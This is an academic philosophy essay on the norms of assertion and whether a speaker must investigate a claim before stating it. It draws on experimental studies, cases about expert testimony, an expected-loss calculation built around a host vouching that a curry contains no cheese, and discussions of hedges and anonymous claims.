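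Philosophers disagree about whether the host is justified. *Opportunity costs and resource allocation problems* discusses "normative defeat", the idea that evidence a person should have had can count against their belief even if they never saw it. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion holds that people are obliged to form beliefs on the evidence available to them, and treats resistance to easily available evidence as a malfunction. If these views are right, the justification norm may forbid the host's statement, because she should have seen the notice.

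Matheson rejects this approach. He discusses Jason Baehr's example of George, an incurious man who once learned from a reliable source that research had found no serious danger in second-hand smoke, and who has never heard about the later research. Baehr thinks George's laziness makes his belief unjustified. Matheson replies that if laziness did that, nobody could know anything through lazy inquiry, and Sally plainly knows the score. This reply is too quick, because Sally ended up with the evidence she had tried to avoid, whereas George is still missing his. Someone could hold that missing evidence undermines a belief without holding that laziness always does.

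Suppose instead that the supermarket never recalled the curries, so the host's filter has deleted nothing relevant. She has read an accurate label, and most people would say she knows that there is no cheese in the curry. She satisfies all four norms. But if there had been a recall, she would have told her guest the same thing, because she had arranged not to hear about it. If anything is wrong with her statement, it is how she went about finding out, which none of the norms covers.

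Matheson calls a belief "robustly justified" if the person's evidence supports it and she got that evidence through responsible inquiry. He compares a belief that is only supported by the evidence to a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a robustly justified belief to a sound argument, whose premises are also true. A fifth norm could require inquiry by allowing speakers to assert only what they were robustly justified in believing. But Matheson considers robust justification valuable and denies that knowledge requires it, so this norm would often forbid people to say what they knew.

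*Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* leaves justification unchanged and adds a separate duty to acquire evidence, which seems better. We can then say that the host had good grounds for her statement and that she was careless, both of which seem true.

### The experiments

Philosophers have mostly tested these norms against their own reactions to examples. Turri published the first experiments on the question in 2013. In his main story, Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is "not perfect" but extremely accurate. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory, which lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others that it was wrong and she didn't have the watch. Turri asked them whether Maria should tell her guest that she has one. Nearly everyone said yes if she had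 the watch, but most said no if she didn't, although her evidence was the same in both versions.

Turri concluded that people's norm of assertion requires truth. In later studies he varied whether the speaker knew. In one story, an employee asks Mallory, the manager of a farmers' market, whether avocados contain vitamin K. Nearly everyone thought that she should say they do if she knew it, and almost nobody thought so if she didn't. Turri reports that knowledge multiplied the odds of a "yes" by nearly 350 and describes this as making people 35,000% more likely to say yes. The effect is huge, but odds are not probabilities. If "yes" answers rose from 5% to 95%, the odds would increase by a factor of

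(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 361,

though people would be only 19 times as likely to say yes.

In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel suspected that two details had produced the results about Maria. She knew her inventory was fallible, which might have made participants doubt that she was justified. And her wish to get it right might be the only reason people think she "should" not say something false. Reuter and Brössel divided 213 people into four groups, and each group read a version in which Maria consults an electronic database, says she has the watch, and is wrong. The versions varied in whether Maria knew the database sometimes failed, and in whether participants were asked what she should say or what she was permitted to say.

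| | "Should Maria tell her guest?" | "Was Maria permitted to tell her guest?" |
|---|---|---|
| Maria knows the database is fallible | 18.5% yes, 68.5% no | 76.9% yes, 13.8% no |
| The story doesn't mention this | 62.5% yes, 35.7% no | 87.8% yes, 8.2% no |

Either change alone turned a majority against Maria's statement into a majority in favour. Reuter and Brössel then compared false claims made for good reasons with true claims made for bad ones. In one story, Maria recently saw a Rolex in her safe and says there is one there, but a burglar has taken it. Of 44 people, 40 thought she was permitted to say so. In the other story, she forgets that she ever bought the watch and says there isn't one in the safe, which is true only because a burglar has taken it. Of 43 people, 11 thought this was permitted, 21 thought it was not, and the rest chose "Other / Don't know". A second pair of stories,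 about whether a friend was at a costume party, gave similar results.

In 2021 Markus Kneer published a study of 1,091 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. He varied whether a claim was true and whether the speaker had good evidence for it. In all three countries, people tended to find false claims acceptable if the speaker had good evidence for them, but not if the evidence was poor. An earlier experiment of his found that a hunch was not enough to make a claim acceptable, which counts against the belief norm.

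Also in 2021, Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann examined how participants understood the word "should". "You should turn left" can mean that turning left will get you where you want to go, or that you have an obligation to turn left. They repeated Turri's first experiment and then asked participants what they had meant. Most had meant that Maria would not achieve her aims by saying she owned the watch, not that she would be breaking a rule. When Marsili and Wiegmann changed the tense of the story and took other steps to make participants think about obligations, most gave answers that fit the justification norm.

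Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that Maria broke the rule but had a good excuse, and that people are bad at telling an excusable violation from no violation. Turri and Peter Blouw had found that when someone breaks a rule blamelessly, about half of people deny that she broke it. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, answer that far more than half accepted the false but reasonable claims. Marsili and Wiegmann also let participants say that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently, and almost nobody chose this. Kneer and Marsili are partly reviewing their own work, but this seems to be good evidence that people regard these assertions as permissible.

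None of these experiments tested failure to inquire. The researchers varied the truth of the claim, the quality of the evidence, what the speaker knew and the wording of the question. They didn't compare a speaker who had looked into the matter with one who had the same evidence but hadn't bothered to. In Reuter and Brössel's story about bad reasons, Maria's fault is forgetfulness. Reuter and Brössel also mention one of Turri's later stories, in which someone hears a loud bang and jumps to the conclusion that it was a shot. This comes closer, but a hasty person usually has poor evidence as well, so people might be objecting to the haste or to the evidence.

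In another of Turri's studies, a barista named Christina is writing the day's menu. Some of her customers have severe nut allergies, and she has noticed a pattern in her supplier's shipments that strongly suggests the latest coffee contains no traces of pine nuts. Participants' judgments about whether she should write this on the menu depended most on whether they thought she knew it. The study could usefully have asked whether she should have telephoned the supplier first.

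The participants' explanations suggest that checking may matter to them. One person thought that Maria, knowing her database was fallible, couldn't be sure "without checking her collection". Researchers could test this with two stories in which Maria has the same database, but her watches are in the next room in one and in a distant bank vault in the other. Her evidence would be the same in both. If people were more critical of her when she could have checked in ten seconds, they would be applying a standard that none of the four norms includes.

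### Doctor Matilda

Lackey thinks that even knowledge may not be enough if the speaker is an expert. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, quote her main example. Matilda, an experienced oncologist, orders an ultrasound and an MRI for her patient Derek, who has had severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student in oncology training, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda believes her and tells Derek, "I am very sorry to tell you this, but you have pancreatic cancer."

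Lackey holds that Matilda knows this, because Nancy is reliable, but shouldn't flatly assert it. As Derek's oncologist, Matilda should be able to at least partly explain or justify the diagnosis, and she may also have a duty to look at the results herself. Lackey's proposed rule applies when an expert's knowledge is both second-hand and isolated, meaning that she knows almost nothing relevant to the claim except what someone told her.

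Bird and Hills reject the rule. Their first counterexample is a family doctor who orders blood tests because she suspects an infection. The laboratory reports that the patient is anaemic, and she tells him so. She could hardly have analysed the blood herself. They then imagine Sarah, a haematologist who could have done so. Her laboratory sends her only the results in straightforward cases, but includes the underlying data if anything is difficult to interpret. When it reports a straightforward case of anaemia, she tells the patient. Repeating the analysis would waste her time and give the same answer.

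Their most important argument is that science depends on experts trusting each other. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, gave the public figures on infections, deaths and vaccines, most of which other people had worked out. Under Lackey's rule, he should not have asserted many of them. A physicist who leads a large project may likewise announce a result that depends on one team's experiment and another team's proof. She could spend weeks checking their work, and would probably be less reliable than they were.

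They also argue that the rule has absurd consequences. Matilda may say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer, since she needs no expertise in oncology to know that Nancy is reliable. She may also say that if Nancy knows it, it is true. But she may not say what obviously follows, which is that Derek has cancer. Bird and Hills write out a conversation in which Derek becomes more and more bewildered by this. (Their version makes it easier for Matilda to rely on Nancy, who is now a first-rate oncologist and no longer a student.)

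The conversation is certainly absurd, but Derek learns different things from the two statements. If Matilda says, "Nancy went through your scans and she's sure it is cancer," he knows who looked at them and can ask for a second opinion. If she only says, "You have cancer," he will probably assume that she looked at them herself. So the longer answer can be better, even though the shorter one follows from it.

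Bird and Hills explain the cases that support Lackey in much this way. In another of her examples, Smith, a NASA manager who has neglected his duties, knows the cause of the *Challenger* disaster only because a co-worker told him that morning. He states the cause to a congressional committee that has called him to testify as an expert. Bird and Hills agree that the committee could feel cheated, but they think this is because it had invited Smith to use his expertise on this question. They imagine a case in which the intended witness falls ill and the chair calls an engineer from the audience, who repeats what the witness told him. The committee may then be disappointed, but it has no reason to feel cheated. Bird and Hills suggest that they don't share Lackey's reaction to Matilda because they use a national health service, where patients rely on the system more than on a particular specialist.

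This seems right, and it means an expert's authority doesn't generally require her own investigation, though it does require that somebody competent has investigated and that she has good reason to think so. Sarah can rely on a short report because she knows how the laboratory handles difficult samples. If it had just replaced its staff and stopped sending her the difficult ones, she would have to find out more before she told a patient anything.

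An expert can also mislead people about how many investigations there have been. In one of Matheson's examples, two economists, Kat and Pat, are each asked to work out whether a tax plan will add to the deficit. Kat studies it for a month. Pat watches the World Cup, then overhears Kat in a bar telling a friend that the plan will add to the deficit. Matheson allows that Pat may be as justified as Kat in believing this. But if both of them report it, whoever set the task will think that two economists have worked it out separately. Pat's claim is true, and she knows it, but she has given her readers false confidence in it.

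### Rules of belief and rules of inquiry

Philosophers have recently given more attention to norms of inquiry, which are rules about when and how far to look into a question. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that these norms conflict with familiar rules of belief. She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn a great deal in that hour by watching the people walking past or working out the consequences of what she already knows. But if she does much of this, she will lose count.

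One familiar rule permits a person to form any belief for which she has excellent evidence. Friedman's Zetetic Instrumental Principle, a rule of inquiry, requires anyone who wants to answer a question to do what is necessary to answer it. Suppose someone wants to know how many windows a building has, and counting them requires her to ignore the passers-by. The second rule then forbids her to form beliefs about the passers-by that the first rule permits.

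Falbo explains in *The Zetetic* that Friedman's preferred solution is to treat all the rules of epistemology as rules of inquiry. Thorstad (2021), in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, thinks that epistemic rules and rules of inquiry answer different questions, so both can stand despite the tension between them. McGrath, in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, defends evidentialism by separating justification from obligation. He thinks evidentialists can keep their account of which beliefs are justified but need to revise their account of people's epistemic obligations.

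The conflict doesn't by itself require anyone to check before speaking. Suppose Friedman gets distracted while counting windows and sees a bus leave. If someone asks whether it has gone, she can properly say yes. Her mistake was in how she inquired, since she should have been looking at the windows. Thorstad's view fits this case well, and it would also let us criticise how the host with the email filter inquired while accepting that her belief was justified.

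Friedman's principle also applies only to someone who wants to answer a question. The guest wants to know what is in the curry, but the host may not be curious. If she has a duty to read the label before speaking, that duty must apply whether or not she wants to know the answer.

Other philosophers argue more directly for duties to gather evidence. In an example that Falbo adapts from Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard, Claudia reads on an unreliable blog that it is healthy to add a tablespoon of coconut oil to her coffee. She believes it without checking further, and in the example it is true. People would criticise her for this, which suggests that she should have gathered more evidence. Falbo describes an evidentialist reply that nobody would have criticised Claudia if she had suspended judgment. On this view, she was wrong to believe the claim on poor evidence, but she had no duty to gather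 more.

This reply doesn't threaten a duty to investigate before speaking, because that duty applies only if someone makes a claim. Claudia could comply by recommending nothing to her friends. But an evidentialist could extend the reply and say that if she did recommend coconut oil, her only fault would be asserting something on poor evidence. This is hard to deny in Claudia's case, and the justification norm already forbids asserting things on poor evidence. A separate duty to investigate makes a difference only for speakers who have good evidence but have been careless about how they got it or what they might have missed.

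### When thinking is part of inquiring

McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that the duty to believe well sometimes includes a duty to inquire. Several evidentialists, including Feldman, accept the first duty but deny that there is an epistemic duty to inquire. Believing well means having beliefs that are proportioned to one's evidence and based on it. McWilliams points out that when evidence is complex, nobody can do this without thinking it through, and that thinking it through is sometimes also a way of gathering more evidence, and so of inquiring.

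She argues that the evidentialists she discusses must either accept this or adopt views about what evidence a person has that make their theories of justification implausible. For example, we might say that an accountant with a thousand invoices on her desk already has all the evidence that her firm is losing money, but she can hardly base a belief on the invoices until she has added them up.

The implications for speakers depend on how the justification norm is worded. Some philosophers allow people to assert whatever it would be rational for them to believe. The accountant might satisfy that norm with a lucky guess, since the invoices support what she guessed. Other philosophers require the speaker to believe the claim and to be justified in believing it. On McWilliams's argument, the accountant would then have to do the sums before telling the directors that the firm was losing money,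 so a norm of assertion would require inquiry.

It would not require much inquiry of the host. McWilliams's argument is about thinking through evidence a person already has, and the host doesn't have the evidence on a label she has never read. The argument could lead her to think harder about her shopping trip and withdraw her claim, but it would not require her to check the label on the box.

### Knowing and still having to look

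People sometimes check things they already know. Falbo describes a drummer, Sahar, who is filling in an audition form and can't recall the title of a song she has practised for months. She knows the title but searches for it online, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

*Suboptimal Knowledge; or, Groundwork for a Theory of Epistemic Hygiene* argues that people can be obligated to inquire into something they already know. In its example, Tom learned at school that Helsinki is the capital of Finland, and he would confidently say so in a pub quiz. But then an evil genius threatens to destroy the planet unless Tom names the capital correctly on his first try, and Tom has time to look it up. The paper holds that Tom knows the answer but ought to double-check before he gives it.

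The paper also accepts that people ought not to know something and inquire into it at the same time, since it sounds wrong to say "Helsinki is the capital, but I wonder whether it is." This rule is compatible with a duty to inquire, because it forbids only the combination of knowing and inquiring. Tom breaks the rule if he looks up the answer while he still knows it, but he neglects his duty to inquire if he doesn't look it up. The paper concludes that his knowledge itself is defective, or "suboptimal". It compares this knowledge to health, which can be worth protecting even when it falls short of what it should be.

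The weakest assumption here is that Tom has to wonder about the answer to inquire into it. *Inquiry* adopts Friedman's view that to believe something is to treat the question as settled, which makes it hard to see how a confident speaker could investigate her own claim without first giving it up. But a pilot can go through a checklist without doubting that the fuel tanks are full. She only has to look at the gauge carefully and be ready to change her mind. Tom can look up Finland in the same way, and a host who is sure about her curry can still check it.

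If Tom does have to check, then meeting the knowledge norm is not always enough for it to be all right to speak. Defenders of the norm can say that his reason for checking is practical and has nothing to do with the rules of assertion. Or they can say that he no longer knows the answer, because knowledge requires more when so much depends on being right. He would then have to check to satisfy the norm, but only because he lost his knowledge when he was threatened, even though he remembers his geography lessons as well as he did a minute earlier.

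The simpler, practical explanation is that Tom should check because a wrong answer would put the planet at risk. He would have the same reason to check if he had to press a button marked "Helsinki" instead of speaking.

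## How much must a speaker find out, and can a hedge replace checking?

A duty to investigate a claim before asserting it is little use without some idea of how much investigation is enough. Most people would say that it depends on how sure the speaker already is, how much harm a mistake would do, and how hard it would be to check. We can see how far this answer goes by applying some invented numbers to the curry example.

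### The cost of reading the label

Suppose the host is 97% sure that the curry contains no cheese. Reading the label would cut her chance of being wrong to 0.1%. If the bother of reading it counts as 1 unit of harm, a false assurance would do 1,000 units of harm to a guest with a dairy allergy, but only 10 to a guest who dislikes cheese. If she hedges, either guest would skip the curry, a loss of 5 units.

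The expected loss from a choice is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the host assures the allergic guest without checking, the expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. If she reads the label first, it is 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2.

| | Allergic guest | Guest who dislikes cheese |
|---|---|---|
| She says "no cheese" without checking | 30 | 0.3 |
| She reads the label, then answers | 2 | 1.01 |
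| She hedges and he skips the dish | 5 | 5 |

So she should read the label for the allergic guest, and hedge if someone has already thrown the box away. For the other guest it isn't worth getting up. (This ignores the small chance that the label does list cheese and he has to go without.) Checking starts to pay at the level of harm *H* where the first two rows are equal:

0.03*H* = 1 + 0.001*H*, so *H* = 1 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 34.

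Often she won't know whether her guest is allergic, though she could ask him. On these numbers, reading the label is worthwhile if the chance that he is allergic is more than about one in forty.

The 97% is the least reliable number because it is the host's own estimate. If hosts who feel that sure are wrong one time in ten, the expected loss from the unchecked assurance is 100. The host would have to be more than 99.8% sure to be justified in answering the allergic guest without checking the label, and a memory of a shopping trip can hardly support that much confidence.

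The figure of 1,000 is also far too low. If it takes ten seconds to read a label, 1,000 units is less than three hours of reading labels, and an allergic reaction can kill. Raising the figure makes the unchecked assurance even worse, but it also changes how the other two options compare. At a harm of 4,000, the expected loss from reading the label and then answering is 1 + 4 = 5, the same as from hedging. Above 5,000, the guest does better to skip the curry even if the host has already read the label, because the expected harm from the remaining 0.1% risk exceeds the 5 units he loses by going without. This may be why some people with severe allergies bring their own food. It also suggests that the host should tell such a guest, "The label doesn't list any dairy," and let him decide whether a label is good enough.

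### Whose risk is it?

This calculation is more decent than one in which a speaker weighs the effort of checking against her own risk of getting into trouble, since it counts the guest's suffering as if it were hers. But she still does the weighing. Suppose cheese would give the guest a bad night, a harm of 30. The expected burden is then 0.9 for an unchecked assurance and 1.03 for a checked one, so by this calculation the host should stay in her chair. The guest might fairly object that she would be sparing herself the trouble of getting up by leaving him at risk of a bad night.

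He may also care about something she has not considered. If he is a vegan, a mouthful of cheese might do him no physical harm and still upset him for days.

The host can avoid deciding for her guest by saying, "I don't think so, but I haven't looked at the box." By the calculation, she shouldn't say this either, because if he skips the dish, he loses 5 to avoid a risk worth 0.9, and he would be better off not knowing that she hadn't checked. I think this is where the calculation goes wrong. It is his dinner, and she shouldn't hide that she hasn't checked just because he might be too cautious.

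Still, not every listener is entitled to hear what the speaker did and did not check. A guest who mildly dislikes cheese would have little interest in how she shopped. When she answers him without a hedge, she lets him think that her grounds are good enough for his purposes, and they are. If she can't tell whether they are good enough for a particular guest, she should read the label or admit that she hasn't. Calculating expected costs can help her guess what that guest would want, whatever moral philosophers decide about combining such costs with duties, but it doesn't entitle her to overrule him.

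### Standards that rise with the stakes

The belief, justification, truth and knowledge norms each set a single standard for all conversations. Some philosophers prefer norms whose standard varies with the conversation, which Gerken and Petersen call "sliding threshold" norms in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*. In Mikkel Gerken's version, a speaker's assertion must rest on a degree of warrant adequate for the conversation, where warrant is whatever makes her belief reasonable. This is sometimes more and sometimes less than knowing the claim would require. In certain settings, including much scientific testimony, Gerken also expects speakers to be able to state their reasons.

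Defenders of these norms see a forerunner in Grice's maxim "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence," because what counts as adequate evidence can vary. Gerken and Petersen note that Matthew Benton reads the maxim as an implicit knowledge norm, but they wonder why Grice would have written "adequate evidence" if he had meant knowledge.

In *Reasonable Assertions*, McKinnon (2012) defends the Supportive Reasons Norm, which requires better reasons when more is at stake. A witness in a serious trial needs very strong evidence. But someone on a station platform may shout "That's your train. Run!" while still in doubt, if missing the train would be dire and running for the wrong one would not. The norm also requires the setting to have the right "conventional and pragmatic" features. A version in McKinnon's later book adds that the speaker must make the assertion at least partly because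 it meets these conditions.

McKinnon holds that truth is the goal of assertion, but that a speaker can do everything right and still say something false, just as a good bet can lose. Suppose Alan and Bonnie each put $1,000 into a pot when Bonnie has a 95% chance of winning. Her expected winnings are 0.95 × $2,000 = $1,900, which is $900 more than she put in. Her bet was good and Alan's was bad, even if Alan wins. In the same way, a taxi driver who has just driven to the concert hall gives a friend good directions even if roadworks have since made another route quicker.

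This fits the host with the misprinted label, but it is a poorer fit for the host who never looked, because poker players risk their own money and she is risking her guest's health. McKinnon holds that a professional gambler should be neutral about risk, so that a coin toss worth a penny on average is as good as a certain penny. That makes sense for someone who will play thousands of hands, because the losses will average out, but an allergic guest could die before that happens.

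The comparison does give a reason to check, however. McKinnon judges players on their decisions, not their cards, because they control only their decisions. Speakers usually control how much they look into a claim, so by the same reasoning we can judge them on that too. In defending the taxi driver, McKinnon mentions that the driver's position did not result from "any failure of epistemic due diligence". None of the norm's conditions mentions diligence, but the example would be much less convincing if the driver had missed a large roadworks sign because he was looking at his phone.

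The norm's most disputed feature is that it allows some statements the speaker knows to be false. A physics teacher may tell young pupils that electrons behave according to the Bohr model, an outdated picture of electrons orbiting the nucleus like planets, because this is the best way for the pupils to learn the truth later. Goldberg, in *The Norms of Assertion*, a review of McKinnon's book, objects with the case of Smith, whose friend Jones is very good at maths but badly lacks confidence. Smith knows that Jones discounts all praise, so he tells her she is the best in the class, hoping she will conclude that she is very good. His assertion, like the teacher's, is meant to lead the listener to the truth, but Goldberg denies that this makes it warranted, however kind it is. The objection seems right. Even on McKinnon's view, though, the reasons have to concern what the listener will come to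 know, so a host couldn't justify a false assurance by saying it put her guest at ease.

Defenders of the knowledge norm have other ways to explain why stakes matter. In Jessica Brown's example, which Gerken and Petersen discuss, a surgeon knows which kidney to remove but shouldn't operate before checking the patient's records. As with Tom and the capital of Finland, defenders can say that her duty to check comes from her profession rather than the norm, or that she no longer knows because the stakes are so high. *Assertion, Stakes and Expected Blameworthiness* rejects the second explanation. It argues that philosophers have misread the usual examples of high and low stakes, and that we can explain them without making knowledge depend on practical matters. Turri has suggested that when the stakes are very high, the speaker is no longer making an assertion. This is hard to accept in the curry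 example, because the host would be asserting something to one guest but not to the other while saying the same sentence in the same tone.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who has good enough grounds to act on a claim always has good enough grounds to assert it. In *Same, Same But Different*, Gerken discusses the dispute between Brown, who thinks the standards are distinct, and Martin Montminy, who thinks they are the same. Hinchman's example of the bowl of snacks supports Brown, because the man ate from it himself but wouldn't tell a friend with a nut allergy that it was free of nuts. Similarly, a host's willingness to eat the curry herself doesn't show that she may vouch for it.

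### What a hedge can and can't do

A hedge helps the guest only if it changes what he does. The table assumes that he hears "I think so, but I haven't read the box" and leaves the curry alone. If he takes this for politeness and eats it anyway, he runs the same 3% risk as before. If one allergic guest in five ignores the hedge, its expected cost is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10,

which is twice what it seemed to be.

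Some hedges are easier to ignore than others. "I think" can express doubt, but people also say it out of modesty or to introduce an opinion they hold firmly. "I haven't read the box" is more useful, because the guest learns from it what the host hasn't checked and where he can find the answer. Speakers who hedge everything are the hardest to interpret. If the host says "I think" about both the curry and her own address, her guest can't tell which she is unsure about.

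A hedge can be so vague that nobody knows what the speaker has committed herself to. If the host calls "Should be fine!" over her shoulder, the guest might hear an assurance or only a hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Fricker has argued that an utterance isn't an assertion if the hearer can't fully determine what the speaker means or what force she means it to have, though several philosophers have objected. If Fricker is right, the host hasn't asserted anything, and a duty limited to assertions would not apply to her. But the guest may well start eating, and if she sees him pick up his fork, she can hardly defend herself by saying that her remark was too unclear to count.

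Gerken and Petersen report that Fricker takes a similar view of hints: a speaker never has to know that what she hints at is true, because it is so hard to establish what she intended to convey. That difficulty is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to hold her to account, since the speaker herself usually knows what she meant.

When the host hedges clearly, she meets the duty to investigate before speaking, since she hasn't presented herself as better placed to know than she is. She may still be at fault, but for a lack of hospitality. On the numbers above, her hedge saves her ten seconds but leaves the allergic guest without dinner, and if he can't reach the box, only she can check it.

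Hedges do much less for the person being talked about than for listeners. Suppose a speaker says of a colleague, "I haven't checked this, but I heard he was caught driving drunk." She is honest about her evidence, so her listeners have no complaint. The colleague does, because they will probably watch how much he drinks at the next party, and some will repeat the story without the hedge. A speaker who can't check a damaging rumour usually owes it to the person it is about to keep it to herself.

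### "Some people say" and "do your own research"

Some phrases that look like hedges mainly protect the speaker. *Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) gives the example of someone who says that, according to some people, vaccines cause cancer, and that listeners should look into it for themselves. The speaker has spread a falsehood without endorsing it, and if anyone objects, he can reply that some people do say this.

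The duty to investigate has to cover what a speaker invites listeners to take seriously, as well as what he states. Suppose someone reads posts claiming that vaccines cause cancer, then tells others, "Some people say vaccines cause cancer." Taken literally, his statement is one he has checked, but he raises a worry and leaves other people to find out whether it is justified. Reporters still need to be able to say what others believe, and "Some people say vaccines cause cancer, and here is why they are wrong" is a useful sentence.

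"Do your own research" can serve several purposes in an argument. Ballantyne and colleagues describe people who make a claim without evidence and then use the slogan to suggest that the evidence is there for anyone who makes the effort. It can also make listeners doubt themselves, because it implies that the speaker has read more than they have. If someone asks for evidence, the speaker can reply that he has done his research and they should do theirs, which doesn't answer the question. And it can serve as a disclaimer, like "let the buyer beware", so that he can keep his claim without having to answer for it if it is false. (Disclaimers raise a similar question in law.)

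This resembles Hinchman's speaker, who says "don't take my word for it" and sends her listener to a book. But she gives him a source he can check. The host does the same if she slides the box across the counter. Reading the label takes the guest 1 unit of effort, just as it would have taken her, and he learns as much as she would have. A parent who wants to know whether vaccines cause cancer can't check in ten seconds, and may not be able to in a year.

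Passing the work to listeners is also wasteful when there are many of them. If a caterer tells a hundred people to check the sauce for themselves, a hundred people have to read the label instead of one. Suppose instead that they all merely dislike cheese, and she tells them without checking that the sauce contains none. The expected loss is 100 × 0.3 = 30. If she reads the label first, it is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. These figures are the same as for a single allergic guest. Someone might doubt that a hundred unpleasant mouthfuls are as bad as one allergic reaction, but she could spare them all by reading one label. This is partly why Saul's health official should check the infection figures before a press conference, while Saul's bartender perhaps needn't check them before chatting to a friend.

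### Anonymous speakers

The caterer's guests know whom to blame if the sauce contains cheese, but people who find a dish in an office kitchen with an unsigned note saying "No dairy" may not know who wrote it. Goldberg (2013) argues in *Anonymous Assertions* that people are entitled to expect less of an anonymous statement like this.

He counts a speaker as anonymous to an audience if her identity is in some way hidden and, as a result, they can't currently find out that the message is hers and she can reasonably expect that they won't. An author whose name is on the cover is not anonymous, even if her readers never look at it.

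Goldberg assumes everyone knows that assertions have to meet some standard of evidence. Listeners also know that speakers who fall short of it usually lose their reputations, friends or jobs. Readers trust a *New York Times* reporter they have never heard of partly because the paper has a reputation to protect. An anonymous speaker has much less to fear, so even a scrupulous one may become a little careless. Her audience can work this out, as she can foresee. They therefore have a general reason to doubt what she says, and it may be unreasonable for them to believe her even when they could reasonably have believed her if she had said the same thing face to face.

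Goldberg allows for exceptions. A reader who knows a subject well may recognise that only someone who knew it too could have written a particular post. A trusted group can vet anonymous statements and take responsibility for those it lets through, as a newspaper might for a source who fears retaliation. On sites like Wikipedia, anyone can correct a mistake, so readers can rely on many people watching for errors.

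This is convincing as an account of what readers should believe, but it doesn't excuse anonymous speakers, because on Goldberg's view the norm of assertion stays the same and only the expectations fall. The allergic employee would be wise to leave the dish alone. But if he eats it and falls ill, whoever wrote the note can't say that he should have known better than to believe it, because she wrote it so that people would believe it.

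Anonymity gives listeners a reason for caution, as a hedge does, but doesn't state it. Someone who writes "I think there's no dairy in this, but I used a shop-bought stock" has told her colleagues what to be careful about. If she leaves an unsigned note saying "No dairy", they have to infer from the missing signature that they should be careful, and many won't.

### Experts, amateurs and advocates

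People who speak outside their own field often have an audience that doesn't know they are doing so. Hayward (2019), in *Three duties of epistemic diligence*, considers academics who comment on whether one country should intervene in another by force. He thinks it is not enough for them to keep quiet about what they don't know when a mistaken belief could help to start a war.

The first duty Hayward proposes is to avoid being deceived, so as not to deceive others by accident. This duty covers assumptions as well as assertions. Philosophers who debate torture often imagine a captured terrorist who knows where a ticking bomb is. Hayward cites Henry Shue's criticism that the example misrepresents torture, which in practice needs an institution with trained staff. A writer can present the example as a pure thought experiment and still leave readers with a false idea of what torture achieves.

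Hayward's other duties are to protect people from being misled and to help correct false accounts that are already accepted. He regards correction as a collective duty, since it can take a team of experts and persistence. He thinks even a non-expert can check an official report for contradictions and compare it with other sources. Staying silent can breach these duties, because it can amount to accepting a claim that is quite possibly false.

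So they require much more than the duty to investigate before speaking, which a person can always meet by making no claim. They may also conflict with it. An academic who feels obliged to expose a misleading report has to speak about a subject she doesn't know well, and Ballantyne and colleagues count specialists who pronounce on other people's fields among the signs of a crisis of expertise. Hayward warns that an anomaly doesn't refute a well-supported account, since experts run into anomalies all the time. An amateur who finds one would do well to write "I can't reconcile these two figures", and not "The report is false", until a specialist has had a chance to explain them.

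Researchers pose the opposite problem, because they often assert theories in their own field that they don't know to be true. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher discusses Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist who has argued in print that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold, it was "a 7 out of 10". He was less confident in his theory than the host is about her curry, yet we have been telling her to read the label even though she is 97% sure.

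Fleisher thinks that Larson did nothing wrong. Researchers make some assertions to advocate a theory and others to report evidence. He imagines a biologist called Gerry who argues that if a DNA test gives a certain result, people domesticated dogs twice. She reports that she ran the test and got that result, and concludes that people domesticated dogs twice. Her colleagues will dispute the theory, which will help the field by prompting new arguments and experiments. But they will take her word for the test result and build on it, so she needs much stronger grounds for reporting it. Fleisher objects to Goldberg's 2015 account of assertion because it sets one standard for a whole conversation, and a standard low enough to allow Gerry's conclusion would also allow her to report the test result carelessly.

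Fleisher expects an advocate to have what he calls endorsement instead of belief. Endorsing a theory means committing to defend it and work on it to help inquiry succeed. It can be rational to endorse a theory that is probably false, for example if it is testable or if too few people are working on it.

This explains well how Gerry can meet the duty to investigate. She has to check her result carefully, but she needn't settle how many times people domesticated dogs before joining the argument about it, because the argument is meant to settle that. This approach works only if her audience knows what she is doing. Another biologist who reads "people domesticated dogs twice" will look for a counterargument, but a newspaper reader will probably just repeat it. Larson gave the journalist what that reader needed by putting a number on his doubts.

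### Would anyone be able to say anything?

People might object that all this checking and hedging would make ordinary conversation impossible, since they tell each other hundreds of things a day and learned most of them from someone else. The earliest use of "do your own research" that Ballantyne and colleagues found is from Milton William Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who told his audience to "believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". Anyone who said only what they had proved that way would have little to say about history, medicine or the news.

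Levy (2022) makes the strongest case against routine checking in *In Trust We Trust*. He points out that the paper reporting the detection of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have verified what all the others did. A scientist who spent all her time checking other people's work would do no research of her own and still cover only a tiny part of what she relies on. Science makes more progress when researchers trust each other's reports and investigate only if something seems wrong.

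Levy also thinks checking can destroy trust. If parents ask a friend to babysit and then install cameras to watch her, she can reasonably complain that they don't trust her at all. People also can't easily decide to become only slightly more suspicious. The signs of honesty are ambiguous, so once someone starts looking for deceit, a friend's warmth begins to look like manipulation, and each new suspicion makes the next one easier.

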